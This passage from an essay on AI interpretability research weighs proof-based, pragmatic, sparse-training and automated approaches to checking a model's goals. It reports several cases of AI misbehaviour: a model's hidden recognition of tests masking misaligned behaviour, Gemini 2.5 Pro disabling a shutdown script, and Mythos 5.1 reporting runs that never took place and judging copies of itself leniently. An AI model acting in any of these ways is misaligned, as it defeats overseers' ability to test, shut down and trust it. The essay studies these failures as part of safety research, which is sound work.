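One reply is that a goal claim requires only an account of certain choices and a bound on the rest, not a summary of everything the model knows. The account can also be very long if a program checks it, and ARC expects its explanations to be about as long as the list of weights. This answers the argument about paragraphs, but the goal claim then depends entirely on the bound, which nobody can yet supply.

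They also argue that compressing a model loses the exceptions, which are often where the risks are. The evidence from small networks supports this, as does the attention head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that broke a simple rule about years. But the objection applies less to compact proofs, where omitting exceptions lowers the guarantee instead of going unnoticed.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study patterns of activity across many units, just as meteorologists forecast the weather without tracing molecules. They point out that models often keep most of their behavior when researchers remove whole layers, which suggests that single components reveal little. They also report that their approach has made models more honest and harder to attack. The analogy is weaker for hidden goals, because nobody can routinely check a claim about what a model would do if it were certain that no one was watching,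 the way meteorologists can check every forecast against the next day's weather.

Their last argument is the field's track record. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision, barely changed when researchers randomized layers of the network. A DeepMind team spent months finding the units behind one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and those units did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests.

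Most of these failures involve methods based on inputs or activations, so they are weaker evidence against analyzing weights. Since the article appeared in May 2025, developers have also begun to use activation-based methods in their audits. But parameter decomposition, which starts from the weights, has needed more data as researchers applied it to larger models.

### The pragmatic turn

Neel Nanda, who led the best-known analysis of modular addition, has also moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) announced that his team at Google DeepMind had turned to problems whose solutions would directly help make advanced AI safe. The team now measures progress with proxy tasks, which are experiments on current models that give clear feedback. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious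 vision probably dead. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes him as saying that models are too messy for anyone to understand them well enough to give robust guarantees.

The main example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behavior in Anthropic's tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognizing tests. Researchers found a direction in its activations associated with this recognition, and when they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method, a result that Nanda (2025) also emphasizes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

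Sometimes the team needed no access to the model's internals. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied. This is good evidence against a strong drive to avoid shutdown in that setting, although a model that recognized that it was being tested might also have complied.

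The team regrets measuring its progress on sparse autoencoders in 2024 largely by reconstruction error, without knowing how low that error had to be for any practical purpose. Parameter decomposition offers a partial answer, because its developers express the error as an amount of lost training. This shows how large the error is, but not whether the missing part matters for a goal.

ARC draws a different lesson from the field's slow progress, arguing that ambitious researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding enormous models and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones. Language models can easily do the tasks that ARC's tiny networks perform, so ARC considers explaining those networks practically a prerequisite for explaining language models. A pragmatist could reply that failure to explain a network with 432 parameters is a reason to stop. ARC accepts that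 studying its networks might only show how hard the problem is. It describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not as interpretability.

A commenter on the DeepMind post objected that asking how research will be useful steers people away from major discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of theirs. Nanda's team concedes this might be true and wants part of the field to continue basic science. The team expects such work to attract more than its share of researchers anyway, because researchers enjoy it.

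*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that if interpretability has to beat simpler methods on a metric, the work that beats them will survive whether or not it produces understanding. The team replies that a proxy task can test understanding directly. In one such task, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others tried to find it.

The pragmatists are probably right about what helps developers most today. But their success with Sonnet 4.5 was in repairing a behavioral test, which still covers only the situations someone tried. If robust guarantees are out of reach, as Nanda believes, then no claim about a frontier model's goals in untested situations can be as certain as a proof about a small network.

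### Training networks to be easier to read

Developers could also change the networks. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code while forcing most weights to be exactly zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each unit had few connections to trace.

One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early MLP layer has one unit that is active on any quotation mark and another that distinguishes single from double marks. A later attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the mark's type from the second. For tasks like this, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss.

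Gao and colleagues also predicted a mistake from reading another circuit, which estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text. They reasoned that a long list would dilute the signal and cause the model to close too few brackets, and they confirmed this by running the model.

Sparse training therefore addresses the first requirement, a reading of the relevant computation, but it does not bound the contribution of the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues isolated each circuit by replacing all other activations with averages, and the closing-bracket experiment on parameter decomposition showed that this standard kind of test can miss an essential layer. Sparse training also does not address the input distribution or the statement of the goal.

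Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, which is a serious obstacle, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Bilinear layers need much less computation, but reading a new model of either design does not establish an existing model's goals. Gao and colleagues have early results on linking a sparse model to an ordinary one, but any claim about the ordinary model drawn from the sparse one would need its own bound on the mismatch between them.

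### Having AI systems do the reading

AI systems could do much of the work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI agents access to natural language autoencoders and asked them to investigate a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents with baseline tools, and could succeed even without the model's training data. But they were reading activations rather than weights. The evidence on reading raw weights comes from far smaller networks, such as Crayton's game-playing networks, and even there the AI reader was poor at finding mistakes.

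Automation would weaken two of the objections that Hendrycks and Hiscott raise. Months of work on one circuit matter less if thousands of agents can share it, and an explanation does not have to fit in a person's memory if software can check it. AI systems could also look for better proof techniques. An OpenAI model has already found the counterexample that ruled out one of ARC's proposed definitions. But faster reading does not by itself stop worst-case errors from compounding, which requires new mathematics or networks with smaller errors.

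Developers would also have to trust the AI analyst that reads the weights. Mythos 5.1 reported the results of runs that never took place, and an AI analyst could do the same in a report on another model's weights. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 judges bad behavior slightly more leniently when told that another copy of Claude was responsible, by about 0.1 points on a ten-point scale. The effect is small, but it shows why developers should be careful about using a model to evaluate related models.

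The verifiers that Wu and colleagues built for permutation networks return a valid bound even if the explanation they receive is wrong, so the bound would hold even if a deceptive AI system wrote the explanation. But they don't protect against a wrong specification. An AI system could propose a formal definition of "does not undermine its users" and prove that a model satisfies it, but people would still have to judge whether the definition matches what they meant.
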